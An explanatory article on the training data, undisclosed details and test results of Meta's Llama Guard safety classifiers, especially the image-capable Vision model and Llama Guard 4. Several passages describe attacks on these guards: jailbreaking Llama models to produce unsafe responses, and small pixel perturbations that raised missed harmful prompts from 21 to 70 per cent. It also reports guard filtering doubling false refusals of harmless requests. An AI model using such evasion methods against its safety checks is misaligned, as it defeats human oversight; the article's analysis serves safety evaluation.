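Llama Guard 3-8B reads only text, so it can't check images that users send with their questions. In September 2024, Meta released chatbots that accept images, along with Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard model trained on examples that pair text with an image. Seven months later, Meta combined that data with the 8B model's text data to train Llama Guard 4.

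### Harmless apart, unsafe together

Checking the text and the image separately would miss some hazards, because a harmless question and a harmless picture can be unsafe together. In the invented examples below, only one of the four combinations is unsafe.

| Question | Photo of a jar of jam | Photo of a charity box on a bakery counter |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I open this without anyone noticing?" | Safe | Unsafe (S2) |
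| "Where can I buy one of these?" | Safe | Safe |

A guard given only the text would return the same verdict for both photos, and one given only the photo would return the same verdict for both questions, so either could get at most three of the four combinations right. *Safe Semantics, Unsafe Interpretations* (2025) builds a data set entirely from such cases, using ordinary photographs from public collections.

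A model trained on pairs of text and images may not learn to combine them. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. If each image always has the same label, a model can learn the images and ignore the questions. If harmful and harmless questions share the same photographs, the wording alone may be enough to predict the label. In one public test, a classifier given a blank grey picture in place of each photograph still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

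To block both shortcuts, a developer needs examples like the four in the table, which pair each photo with different questions and each question with different photos. Meta reports using diverse prompts and images that cover every hazard category, but doesn't say whether it recombined them this way.

### The training set for Llama Guard 3 Vision

Chi and colleagues report that people wrote the prompts to go with the images. Meta's in-house Llama models wrote both safe and unsafe responses. Meta got the unsafe ones by jailbreaking the models, which means tricking them into ignoring their safety training. Either people or Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama model at the time, then labelled each example. Meta doesn't say what share each labelled.

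The use of Llama 3.1 405B is a little puzzling because the released version accepts only text. Meta had also built unreleased versions that could process images and may have used one of those. Otherwise the model must have worked from a written description of the image or from the text alone. Text alone may be enough to label a response, since a chatbot that explains how to open a charity box will usually mention the box, but it is not enough to label a prompt like "How do I open this without anyone noticing?", which doesn't name the object.

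Meta also took text-only examples from Llama Guard 3's training set and attached a dummy image to each. Meta does not describe these images, which may have been blank. The examples trained the Vision model on hazards for which Meta had few real images. But the text alone determines their labels, so they also teach the model that it can often ignore the image.

The final set had 62,534 examples, with 22,500 for classifying prompts and 40,034 for classifying responses. The first Llama Guard's 13,997 pairs had a label for each prompt and each response, so they would make 27,994 examples if counted the same way. The Vision totals probably include the dummy-image examples, because Chi and colleagues give the totals for the "final dataset" just after describing those examples. The number of examples with a real image is therefore unknown.

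Meta does not say where the real images came from. The people who wrote the prompts could have taken or chosen them, or Meta could have used licensed photographs, public data sets or pictures from its own social networks. One clue is a warning in Meta's prompt guide that the model does not support images made with generative AI. Meta gives no reason, but the most likely one is that the training set contained few or no such images. Meta repeats the warning for Llama Guard 4. This limitation is serious for operators because they usually can't tell whether a user's picture came from a camera or an image generator.

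Meta's documents also give different image sizes. The model card, *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, lists 224 × 224 pixels, while Chi and colleagues report four chunks of 560 × 560 pixels. The second description allows 25 times as many pixels, which could determine whether the model can read the label on a bottle. Chi and colleagues' paper is later and more detailed, so its figure is probably correct.

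### A privacy rule that the policy leaves out

If a user sends a picture of a real person and asks who it is, any response that tries to identify the person counts as a privacy violation (S7). Chi and colleagues trained the model to flag such responses whether or not the name is correct. This makes labelling easier, because the annotator doesn't need to recognise the person.

The written description of S7 covers only "sensitive, nonpublic personal information" that could undermine someone's security. A film star's name is neither sensitive nor nonpublic, so the model could only have learned this rule from the labels. An operator running a film quiz could read the whole policy and still not expect the guard to block the answers. Removing S7 might prevent this, but it would also remove the check for leaked addresses and bank details.

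Meta's card for Llama Guard 4 doesn't mention the rule. The newer model probably follows it anyway, because Meta reused the Vision model's data.

### Strong on responses, weaker on prompts

Chi and colleagues tested the Vision model on Meta's internal data and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Measure | Prompts: Llama Guard 3 Vision | Prompts: GPT-4o | Responses: Llama Guard 3 Vision | Responses: GPT-4o |
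|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.733 | 0.661 | 0.938 | 0.667 |
| Recall | 0.623 | 0.843 | 0.916 | 0.788 |
| Precision | 0.891 | 0.544 | 0.961 | 0.579 |
| False positive rate | 0.052 | 0.485 | 0.016 | 0.243 |

When GPT-4o refused to classify an example, Chi and colleagues counted the refusal as an "unsafe" verdict, which can raise both the model's recall and its false positive rate.

The Vision model missed about 38 per cent of unsafe prompts but only 8 per cent of unsafe responses. Chi and colleagues attribute the gap to ambiguous prompts, such as the question "how do I buy this" with a picture of several objects, where the right label depends on which object the user means. They recommend checking the response in such cases.

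A small comparison in the same paper supports this explanation. Before testing attacks on the guard, Chi and colleagues found that it missed 21 of 100 unaltered harmful prompts with images, but only 4 of 100 without images. But ambiguity may not be the only cause. The model also had far fewer training examples for prompts than for responses, and Llama 3.1 405B may have mislabelled prompts whose images it couldn't see.

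The high score on responses is weak evidence that the model can interpret images. Chi and colleagues altered the pixels by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 to make the guard more likely to answer "safe". The share of harmful prompts it missed rose from 21 to 70 per cent, but the share of harmful responses it missed rose only from 6 to 22 per cent, and reached only 27 per cent when they could change the pixels without limit. They concluded that the guard relies mainly on the text of the response. This makes altering the image less effective as an attack, but the guard may also miss responses that are dangerous only because of what the image shows.

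F1 on responses also varied by category, from 0.995 for Indiscriminate Weapons to 0.698 for Child Exploitation. The second lowest was Specialized Advice, at 0.764. Meta does not explain the low score for Child Exploitation. The law severely restricts who may possess images of child abuse, so Meta probably had to rely on harmless pictures with harmful text. But the lack of real images can't fully explain the score, since the text-only Llama Guard 2 had already missed 27 per cent of unsafe responses in this category.

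### From Anthropic's prompts to Llama Guard 4

For Llama Guard 4, Meta combined the training data of Llama Guard 3-8B and Llama Guard 3 Vision. It added examples with several images, mostly two to five, and more multilingual text. The mixture has roughly three text-only examples for each example with at least one image.

Hugging Face and NVIDIA describe the mixture differently from Meta. Hugging Face (2025) writes that Meta had previously used the multi-image and multilingual data to train Llama Guard 3 models. This is very unlikely to be true of the multi-image data, because Meta trained Llama Guard 3 Vision on one image per prompt. NVIDIA lists only "Human" as the labelling method, although Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 405B labelled some of the data that Meta reused. Meta does not say who wrote or labelled the new multi-image examples.

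Some of the text goes back to the conversations that Anthropic's crowdworkers had with a chatbot in 2021 and 2022:

| Guard model | Data it inherited | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | Opening messages from Anthropic's conversations | Responses from a Llama model, labels from Meta's staff |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 1's training set | Labels for 11 categories, policies rewritten by Llama 2 70B |
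| Llama Guard 3-8B | Llama Guard 1's English data | Other languages, search, code, responses labelled by Llama 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Text from Llama Guard 3's training set | Dummy images for that text, new prompts with real images, labels from people or Llama 3.1 405B |
| Llama Guard 4 | Data from Llama Guard 3-8B and Llama Guard 3 Vision | Examples with several images, more multilingual text |

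Llama Guard 4's training data could therefore include the same crowdworker question twice, once as plain text from the 8B model's data and once with a dummy image from the Vision model's data.

Llama Guard 4's verdicts have since become training data for other guard models. For *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used models to write requests about images and responses to those requests. They labelled about 1.27 million examples by combining the verdicts of Llama Guard 4 and two other guard models. The three often disagreed, so the team used five levels of risk instead of two, with the middle levels for disputed cases. People checked 4,500 instances from the whole data set, including images on their own, and found 94.3 per cent correct.

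### Why the ratio doesn't give the size

The 3:1 ratio of text-only to multimodal data seems to allow an estimate of the size of Llama Guard 4's training set. If Meta kept all 62,534 Vision examples and used no other multimodal data, there would be 187,602 text-only examples (3 × 62,534), for a total of about 250,000.

But Meta added multi-image examples, and it doesn't say how many Vision examples it kept. The dummy-image examples are a further problem. Each technically contains an image, but Meta could have counted them as text, or removed the dummy images and returned them to the text data. Different assumptions give very different results:

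| Assumption | Multimodal examples | Text-only examples at 3:1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta kept all the Vision examples and added none | 62,534 | 187,602 | 250,136 |
| Meta kept them all and added 30,000 multi-image examples | 92,534 | 277,602 | 370,136 |
| Half were dummy-image examples that Meta counted as text, and it added none | 31,267 | 93,801 | 125,068 |

The 30,000 and the half are only illustrations. The ratio is also approximate, and values from 2.5 to 3.5 would put the text-only examples in the first row between about 156,000 and 219,000. The ratio may also describe how often Meta drew each kind of example during training, in which case some examples could have appeared several times. Meta gives no total for the 8B model's data that could settle the question.

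### Results with one image and with several

Meta compared Llama Guard 4 with the Vision model on an internal test of responses. It published the new model's scores and the change from the old one, from which the old scores follow by subtraction:

| Images in the prompt | Guard model | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| | Llama Guard 4 | 41% | 9% | 38% |
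| Several | Llama Guard 3 Vision (last image only) | 41% | 10% | 35% |
| | Llama Guard 4 | 61% | 9% | 52% |

The larger gain was on prompts with several images, where recall rose by 20 points. Part of that gain arose because the older model accepts only one image. Meta gave it the last image in each prompt, so it could not detect hazards that depended on an earlier one. These prompts most often contained three images, and Meta warns that performance may differ with many more.

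Recall rose by 10 points even in the single-image comparison, which is fairer. Meta describes no new single-image data for Llama Guard 4. The improvement may have come from the newer base model, the added text, or skills that carried over from the multi-image examples.

As with the multilingual scores, these figures can't be compared directly with those from Meta's older test, where the Vision model's recall on responses was 0.916. Unsafe responses also seem to make up a smaller share of the newer test, which lowers F1. The share is about 11 per cent, judging by the single-image figures, compared with 30 per cent in the older test. This estimate is rough because Meta averaged the newer scores across categories.

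### Image tests from outside Meta

Three projects tested both guards on multimodal data, and Llama Guard 4 did better in all three. Two others tested only Llama Guard 4.

| Test | Llama Guard 3 Vision, F1 | Llama Guard 4, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GuardTrace-VL* | 0.733 | 0.796 |
| *SingGuard* (2026), average of eight data sets | 0.410 | 0.503 |
| Wang and colleagues, average of seven tasks | 0.287 | 0.451 |
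| Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, prompts | – | 0.388 |
| The same, responses | – | 0.427 |
| *PGuard* (2026), prompts | – | 0.474 |
| The same, responses | – | 0.505 |

All five projects were developing guards of their own, and none of the tests follows Meta's policy exactly. These differences could lower the scores of both Llama Guards, but they probably don't explain most of the weakness. Wang and colleagues also ran four text-only tests, where policies differ too, and Llama Guard 4 averaged 0.744, not far behind the 0.806 of GuardReasoner-VL-7B, a guard from another research group. The gap was much wider on the multimodal tasks, where Llama Guard 4 scored 0.451 and GuardReasoner-VL-7B scored 0.736.

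Part of that gap comes from images without text, which Meta says Llama Guard 4 is not designed to classify. The Vision model had an F1 of zero on two of Wang and colleagues' seven tasks, including one made up of images alone. Without those two tasks, the averages rise to 0.401 for the Vision model and 0.542 for Llama Guard 4. "Safe" may even be the correct label for some of these images, because Meta's policy covers responses that encourage or enable harm, and a photograph of a gun does not necessarily do either.

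Xiang and colleagues' test gave the best results. Each example includes a chatbot's written reasoning as well as its answer, and much of the harmful content is therefore in the text. They made some of the pictures with image generators, and Meta's guards officially do not support generated pictures.

Of the eight data sets in *SingGuard*, both guards did worst on VLSBench, whose developers worded the questions so that the text does not reveal the danger in the picture. The Vision model had an F1 of 0.073 and Llama Guard 4 had 0.116, close to the 0.129 that *PGuard* reports for Llama Guard 4. Wang and colleagues list VLSBench as containing only unsafe requests, so a guard can't raise a false alarm and its precision is 1. Recall is then F1 / (2 − F1), or about 4 per cent for the Vision model and 6 per cent for Llama Guard 4 in *SingGuard*'s test. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba,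 had an F1 of 0.758 in the same test, or a recall of about 61 per cent. A model of this size can clearly do the task, but Llama Guard 4 did not learn it from its image data.

The Vision model's errors are mostly missed hazards rather than false alarms. *Self-adaptive Dataset Construction for Real-World Multimodal Safety Scenarios* (2025) found that it correctly classified 99.3 per cent of safe responses but only 47.9 per cent of unsafe ones.

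Llama Guard 4 also performs poorly on conversations that develop over several turns. *LLaVAShield* (2025) reports that it detected the unsafe user messages in 33 of 129 such conversations with images, or 26 per cent. The total rose only to 50 when a conversation counted as detected if Llama Guard 4, a text-only guard or an image-only guard flagged it. *SingGuard*, using data from the same collection, reports an F1 of 0.373 for Llama Guard 4 on user messages, compared with 0.555 for the Vision model. Meta does not say whether its multi-image training examples spread the images over several turns or put them all in one message.

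## What Meta's documents leave unstated

Meta usually describes the training data for a Llama Guard release by naming an earlier release and listing the new data, so a fact missing from one description tends to be missing from the next. The table covers ten facts that outside researchers would want to know. "Partly stated" means Meta gave the fact vaguely or only for some of the data.

| Fact | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3-8B | Llama Guard 3 Vision | Llama Guard 4 |
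|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size | Stated (13,997 pairs) | Absent | Absent | Stated (62,534 examples) | Partly stated (a ratio) |
| Counts by category | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Source of prompts | Stated (Anthropic's data) | Partly stated (inherited data only) | Partly stated ("human" and synthetic) | Partly stated (unnamed people) | Partly stated (inherited and multilingual data) |
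| Model that wrote the responses | Partly stated (a Llama checkpoint) | Partly stated (inherited data only) | Partly stated (unnamed for code) | Partly stated (in-house Llama models) | Partly stated (inherited data only) |
| Who labelled | Stated (Meta's red team) | Absent | Partly stated (unnamed for search and code) | Partly stated (people or Llama 3.1 405B) | Partly stated (inherited data only) |
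| Agreement between annotators | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Share of synthetic data | Stated (all responses, no prompts or labels) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Counts by language | Stated (all English) | Absent | Partly stated (languages named) | Absent | Absent |
| Source of images | – | – | – | Absent | Absent |
| Checks for overlap with public tests | Absent | Partly stated (one test) | Absent | Absent | Absent |

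The first column is based on Inan and colleagues' paper, although the first model card adds a second source of prompts. The table leaves out the two 1B models. Fedorov and colleagues trained the compressed 1B model to reproduce the 8B model's probabilities, so the gaps in the 8B column affect it too. Elsewhere, Meta names a different model as the one it was trained to imitate.

### From counts to a ratio

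By this count, Meta stated six of the nine applicable facts for the first release. For Llama Guard 4, it stated none of the ten in full and four in part. Some of the marks are debatable, but changing a few would not close the gap.

Readers can calculate from the counts Inan and colleagues published that about 67 self-harm prompts went into training the first Llama Guard. For Llama Guard 4, Meta gives only the 3:1 ratio of text-only to multimodal data. That ratio is consistent with a total of 125,000 or 370,000 examples, depending on the assumptions.

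Meta doesn't explain why it became less specific about the training data, but the type of document may be the reason. Each exact total comes from a research paper about a single guard model, whereas Llama Guard 2 and 4 seem to have only model cards, which are mainly for developers who want to run the models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* is also a research paper, but it covers a whole family of chatbots. A steady move towards secrecy is a weaker explanation, because Meta published the Vision model's totals in November 2024, after two releases without any.

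The Llama Guard 2 card is the most open about overlap between training and test data. In the copy on Hugging Face, Meta reports that the model's training set overlapped with the test portion of BeaverTails-30k, a public safety data set. Both data sets use Anthropic's prompts and may have split them differently between training and testing. A guard can score well on prompts it saw in training by remembering them, so Meta made new BeaverTails splits that matched its own split of Anthropic's data.

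The later text guards inherit prompts from the same source, but Meta mentions no such check for them. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives response F1 scores on BeaverTails of only 0.679 for Llama Guard 3-8B and 0.686 for Llama Guard 4. Any remaining overlap would have raised these scores, though probably not by much, since they are so low.

### Three omissions that matter

The share of labels that came from a model is probably the most important missing number. Meta doesn't report it for either Llama Guard 3-8B or the Vision model.

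An operator who doesn't know what share of the Vision model's 40,034 response examples Llama 3.1 405B labelled can't judge how much a second guard from another developer would help. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B mislabelled 5 per cent of the responses it read, always by accepting the same kind of bad advice. If it labelled a tenth of the examples, the set would contain about 200 of these errors. If it labelled nine-tenths, there would be about 1,800, and far fewer human labels to counteract them.

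Counts by category matter most for rare hazards. Self-harm made up 0.6 per cent of the prompts in the first set. At the same share, about 143 of the Vision model's 22,500 prompt examples would cover self-harm. If instead half of those examples were unsafe and Meta spread them evenly over the 13 categories, about 865 would cover self-harm.

The number of self-harm examples in the training data affects what an operator should do about a guard that misses self-harm. If the guard was trained on 143 examples, several hundred more could help a good deal. If it was trained on many thousands, more would probably do little, and the operator should look for a problem in the policy or the labels. Extra training can change a guard's behaviour. When Meta trained Llama Guard 2 on BeaverTails, the model's F1 on that test rose from 0.736 to 0.852, but its false positive rate also rose, from 0.059 to 0.101.

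Meta does not name the labeller for code interpreter abuse. The omission matters because Meta added this category itself and describes it in a single sentence, whereas for some of the MLCommons hazards readers can consult Vidgen and colleagues' rules on difficult cases.

The labels therefore settle many cases that the policy doesn't. For example, a user might ask for a program that fills a computer's memory to test its limits. A security specialist might label the request legitimate, Llama 3 might label it an attack, and an automatic rule would assign the class that Meta had asked the prompt-writing model to produce. An operator who knew which of these three methods Meta had used would know what kind of mistake to test for.

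### Second-hand accounts

Other organisations have filled some of these gaps incorrectly. NVIDIA mistakenly lists Llama Guard 4's labelling method as "Human". The error may come from Meta's reference to "expert human annotators", who wrote part of the new multilingual data. NVIDIA lists the labelling method for the test data as "Undisclosed", which would have been a safer entry for the new training data too.

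*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, describes Llama Guard 4's translated examples as "high-quality". Meta says only that they were "translated from English". *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) says the first Llama Guard was trained on an in-house data set with 14,000 training examples. But Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the prompts, and Meta kept a quarter of the prompt-response pairs for evaluation rather than training.

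In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also treat all 13,997 pairs as training data. They tested 18 guard models and listed the data behind each. For Llama Guard 2 and 3, they could list only Anthropic's data and "In-house Data", with no count. For Llama Guard 4, they listed only "In-house Data". They found training-set sizes for 13 of the 18 models. Of the other five, four are Meta's and one is OpenAI's.

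These omissions also limit research. Wu and colleagues compared two guards built on Qwen3-8B, one trained on 1.19 million examples and the other on 2.80 million. The guard trained on more examples had a higher F1 on responses, 0.861 against 0.836. They call this result suggestive rather than causal, because the quality of the data and the labelling may also have differed. Without the training set sizes, outsiders can't make even this rough comparison between Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4.

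### What other developers publish

NVIDIA discloses far more about its own guard, which it built on Llama 3.1 8B. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, describe a training and test collection of 386,661 examples in nine languages, which NVIDIA has released. They also name the tool used at each step:

1. A Nemotron model picked out English examples tied to a particular culture.
2. Mixtral-8x22B rewrote those examples for other cultures.
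3. Four named models voted on each new label, and the team kept the example only if the vote matched the original label.
4. Google Translate translated the text.
5. An older NVIDIA guard compared the original English with a translation back into English, and the team dropped any example whose verdict changed.

With this much detail, a reader can look for weak points. For example, the last step probably removes many borderline examples, because a small change in wording is more likely to reverse their verdicts. The final guard may then have too few borderline examples to learn from.

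NVIDIA's documents have inconsistencies too. According to NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview* (2025), Qwen3-235B labelled the synthetic samples, whereas Joshi and colleagues say that a jury of models labelled their synthetic jailbreak examples. Wu and colleagues give the size of the collection as 514,617. The data can be downloaded, however, so readers can check the figures themselves.

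Alibaba's Qwen team kept its training data private but published details about it. Of the roughly 1.19 million examples, 41.2 per cent are prompts and 58.8 per cent are responses, and the team breaks both down by language. It names Qwen2.5-72B-Base as one source of unsafe responses, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B among the models that voted on labels. The combined votes had an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled set. Meta has published no such figure for Llama 3's labels.

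The Qwen team's account also has gaps. It mentions both human-annotated and synthetic data but doesn't give the share of each, and its description of the data has no counts by hazard.

Outsiders can inspect some, but not all, of the training data for *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), another Alibaba project. The project combined many publicly available safety data sets and used a model to produce labels and explanations. Wu and colleagues list its training data as an open set, with "200K" in its name, plus in-house data, for a total of 2.80 million examples.

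Meta also disclosed little about the data behind Llama 4, the chatbot family from which it made Llama Guard 4. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* (December 2025) gives the company's Llama 4 disclosures a point on 5 of the 20 indicators that concern data. Meta scored zero on the sources and purpose of synthetic data, the sources of new human-made data, the instructions and working conditions of the people who made it, and the mix of languages.

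These scores do not cover Llama Guard. Meta got the point for data size because it reports about 40 trillion tokens of pretraining data for Llama 4 Scout, but it has not published how many examples it used to turn that model into Llama Guard 4.

### Whether disclosure laws apply

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The law covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*. Every Llama Guard release falls within that period. The summary must include 12 kinds of information, according to *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin. One is the number of data points, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation.

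Whether a guard model counts as generative AI is less clear. Pillsbury's *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* (2024) quotes the definition as AI that "can generate derived synthetic content", such as text, that emulates its training data. Few people would call a verdict such as "unsafe, S2" synthetic content. But the definition is about what a system can do, and Inan and colleagues acknowledge that Llama Guard can complete any text a user gives it. On a literal reading, the law probably covers Llama Guard.

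Meta could also point to an exemption for certain systems used for security. That argument would fit a filter for code interpreter abuse fairly well, but a filter for erotica or unlicensed medical advice seems less like a security system.

Even if California's AB 2013 applies, it is weak. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law asks for "high-level" detail without defining the term and has no compliance mechanism. Mondaq's *AI Legal Updates California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published documents by the deadline, while xAI sued to challenge the law. A search on 5 December 2026 found no AB 2013 document from Meta that covers Llama Guard, although one may exist.

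The European Union's AI Act also requires a public summary of training content, but only from providers of general-purpose AI models. A model counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, so a guard's ability to complete arbitrary text matters less here. Meta trained Llama Guard for one task, so the requirement probably does not cover it. The Act would more clearly require a summary for Llama 4, but that summary would not have to describe the guard's labelled examples.

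### What Meta could publish without the data

There are good reasons not to release everything. A guard's training set contains harmful requests paired with answers that comply, and someone could use those pairs to train a chatbot to comply. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own test data, which they released for safety research with a ban on harmful uses. Examples about child exploitation or chemical weapons call for more caution than a ban on misuse. Search results may contain real people's addresses, and contracts may prevent Meta from sharing vendors' work or licensed photographs. AB 2013 has no trade secret protections, as Crowell & Moring point out, so companies also have a commercial reason to disclose little.

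None of this prevents Meta from publishing totals, counts by category and language, the share of labels from each source, agreement rates, the names of the models it used, or the results of overlap checks. If a contract forbids Meta from naming an image supplier, Meta could say so and still report how many pictures it licensed. Stanford's scoring similarly lets a developer earn the point on payments for licensed data by explaining that its contracts prohibit disclosure.

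Meta has already published the share of unsafe responses that Llama Guard 2 missed in each category, and the Vision model's F1 in each. Attackers can use those figures to see where the guards are weak. Counts of training examples by category might also show them where a guard has little data, but that is less direct evidence of weakness, and the counts would mostly help people trying to fix the guards.

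## What test results show about the changes in data

Meta reported better English scores with each new text release, but those scores can't show whether the newer data improved the classifiers, because Meta also changed the base model and the test each time. It changed the policy for Llama Guard 2 and 3, and the number of parameters for Llama Guard 2 and 4. The most similar pair is Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3-8B, which both have 8 billion parameters and closely related base models, but Meta still added three hazard categories and a new test along with the new data.

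### A new test for every release

None of Meta's English tests covers more than two generations of Llama Guard:

| Meta's English test | Measure | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3-8B | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published with Llama Guard 1, prompts | AUPRC | 0.945 | – | – | – |
| Published with Llama Guard 1, responses | AUPRC | 0.953 | – | – | – |
| Published with Llama Guard 2 | AUPRC | 0.854 | 0.974 | – | – |
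| | F1 | 0.665 | 0.915 | – | – |
| Published with Llama Guard 3, responses | AUPRC | – | 0.927 | 0.985 | – |
| | F1 | – | 0.877 | 0.939 | – |
| Published with Llama Guard 4, responses | F1 | – | – | about 0.53 | 0.61 |

Inan and colleagues tested the first model on a random quarter of the data they had collected, so the same people had labelled the training and test examples under the same policy. When Meta tested the model again with 11 categories instead of 6, its AUPRC fell by about 0.1, which Meta attributes to the added categories.

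The F1 of 0.665 understates how well the first model performed. It wrongly flagged only 2.7 per cent of safe examples. If half the examples were unsafe, it caught about 51 per cent of the unsafe ones, and it would have caught more with a lower threshold.

Llama Guard 2 also scored worse on the next test than on its own. Its F1 fell from 0.915 to 0.877, and its false positive rate rose from 0.040 to 0.081. The model was the same, so the difference comes from the tests.

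The largest drop is in Llama Guard 3-8B's F1 score, from 0.939 to about 0.53. The lower figure comes from Meta's English test results for Llama Guard 4, which appear in Hugging Face's release post. Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 69 per cent, a false positive rate of 11 per cent and an F1 of 61 per cent. These differ from Llama Guard 3-8B's results by +4, −3 and +8 points, which puts the older model at 65, 14 and 53 per cent.

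Meta calculated these figures differently from the earlier ones. It averaged the results for 13 categories, counting rare hazards as much as common ones. This tends to lower the score of a guard that is weak on rare hazards. For example, Llama Guard 2's recall on its own test was about 0.88 overall, assuming half the examples were unsafe, but the unweighted average over its 11 categories was 0.82.

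The new test also seems to contain a smaller share of unsafe responses, about 15 per cent compared with 43 per cent before. That would explain only part of the drop, because with its old recall of 0.931 and false positive rate of 0.040, Llama Guard 3-8B would still have an F1 of about 0.86 on such a test. The rest must come from the weighting, harder examples or different labels. The drop does not show that English performance fell sharply between 2024 and 2025.

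### The ToxicChat experiment

An experiment on the first Llama Guard data set comes closest to testing any of them in isolation. Inan and colleagues took Llama Guard 1 and Llama 2 7B, the model they had made it from, and trained both further on ToxicChat. This data set has about 10,000 examples from real conversations with chatbots. They used 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent of its training data and compared the scores.

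Llama Guard 1 needed only 20 per cent of the ToxicChat training data to match Llama 2 7B trained on all of it, and it did better when both were trained on the same amount. Both models had the same architecture and pretraining, so the advantage must have come from Meta's fine-tuning on its own safety data.

Part of that advantage may have come from Llama Guard 1's earlier training in the task and output format. Before any training on ToxicChat, Llama 2 7B didn't produce usable verdicts, and Inan and colleagues recorded its AUPRC as zero, compared with 0.626 for Llama Guard 1. Llama 2 therefore had to learn the task and format from some of its ToxicChat examples. A fairer comparison would have used a Llama 2 model trained on a different safety data set of the same size.

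The experiment also tests Meta's data only as a whole, so it can't show how much the human labels contributed, or whether responses written by people would have worked as well as those from a Llama model. Meta published no similar experiment for the data it added later.

### Overlap with BeaverTails

Public tests stay the same across releases, unlike in-house tests, but some of their prompts may also be in a guard's training data, as Meta found with Llama Guard 2 and BeaverTails. If the bakery question were one of the shared prompts, it could appear with one response in Llama Guard's training set and another in the BeaverTails test. The guard might then repeat the verdict it learned for that prompt, even though the response is different.

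F1 rose from 0.599 for Llama Guard 1 to 0.736 for Llama Guard 2 on the version of the BeaverTails test that Meta re-split to remove the overlap, according to the model card on Hugging Face. The standard BeaverTails test still has the overlap, which could affect the results of researchers who use it.

BeaverTails also has a lower threshold for calling content unsafe than Meta's policy does. When Meta trained Llama Guard 2 on BeaverTails data, its results improved to match those of MDJudge, another guard trained on that data (F1 of 0.849, false positive rate of 0.098). Most of this gain probably came from learning the test's stricter standard rather than from getting better at applying Meta's own policy.

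The same card contains a likely copying error. It lists identical Llama Guard 1 results, an F1 of 0.737 and a false positive rate of 0.079, for two other public tests, XSTest and OpenAI's moderation set. At least one pair is probably wrong, so the card is poor evidence of progress on those tests.

### Fewer violations, more refusals

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports tests of Llama Guard 3 connected to the largest Llama 3 chatbot, which has 405 billion parameters. These tests measure the guard's effect on a chatbot more directly than the guard's own scores do. When the guard filtered English prompts and responses, violations fell by 86 per cent and refusals of harmless requests rose by 102 per cent.

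Both figures are relative to the chatbot without a guard. The table applies Meta's percentages to an imaginary chatbot that produces 100 violations in one set of conversations and 20 false refusals in another:

| Llama Guard 3 filters | Violations | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20 |
| Prompts only | 24 | 39 |
| Responses only | 25 | 25 |
| Both | 14 | 40 |

Filtering responses alone prevents nearly as many violations as filtering prompts alone and causes far fewer false refusals. In this example, adding the prompt filter to the response filter would prevent 11 more violations but cause 15 more false refusals. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* found a similar pattern with borderline cybersecurity requests, where the false refusal rate was 2 per cent with only the response filter and 10 per cent with both.

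Meta's difficulty in labelling prompts may have contributed to this difference. Even perfect prompt labels wouldn't remove it, though, because a prompt filter blocks some requests that the chatbot would have answered safely. For an operator worried about annoying users, using only the response filter looks like the better starting point.

These results show that Llama Guard 3 is useful, but they do not show whether the new data improved it. Meta did not report the same test with Llama Guard 2 as the filter, or with a version of Llama Guard 3 trained only on the older data.

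### The same tests, several Llama Guards

Outside researchers have run several generations on the same English examples, which at least removes the changing test. The main comparisons come from five projects:

- Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, tested the first three generations on eight public data sets, using six for prompts and five for responses.
- *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares Llama Guard 3-8B and Llama Guard 4 on six sets of English prompts.
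- *AprielGuard* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, covers Llama Guard 2, 3-8B and 4 on 11 public sets with 44,699 examples. About 2 per cent come from a multilingual set, and most of the rest are in English.
- Wu and colleagues ran all four generations on prompts from two public collections and on responses from four chatbot models. Three other models voted on the labels.
- Kang and colleagues also tested all four, on model-written examples based on real rules for fields such as finance, education and social media.

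The table gives F1 scores. The last row is the plain average of Kang and colleagues' 12 published scores for each model.

| Test | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3-8B | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, prompts | 0.697 | 0.755 | 0.789 | – |
| The same, responses | 0.577 | 0.671 | 0.668 | – |
| *OpenGuardrails*, prompts | – | – | 0.762 | 0.724 |
| *AprielGuard*, all examples | – | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
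| Wu and colleagues, English prompts | 0.396 | 0.693 | 0.731 | 0.691 |
| The same, English responses | 0.342 | 0.611 | 0.647 | 0.640 |
| Kang and colleagues, average | 0.264 | 0.578 | 0.441 | 0.459 |

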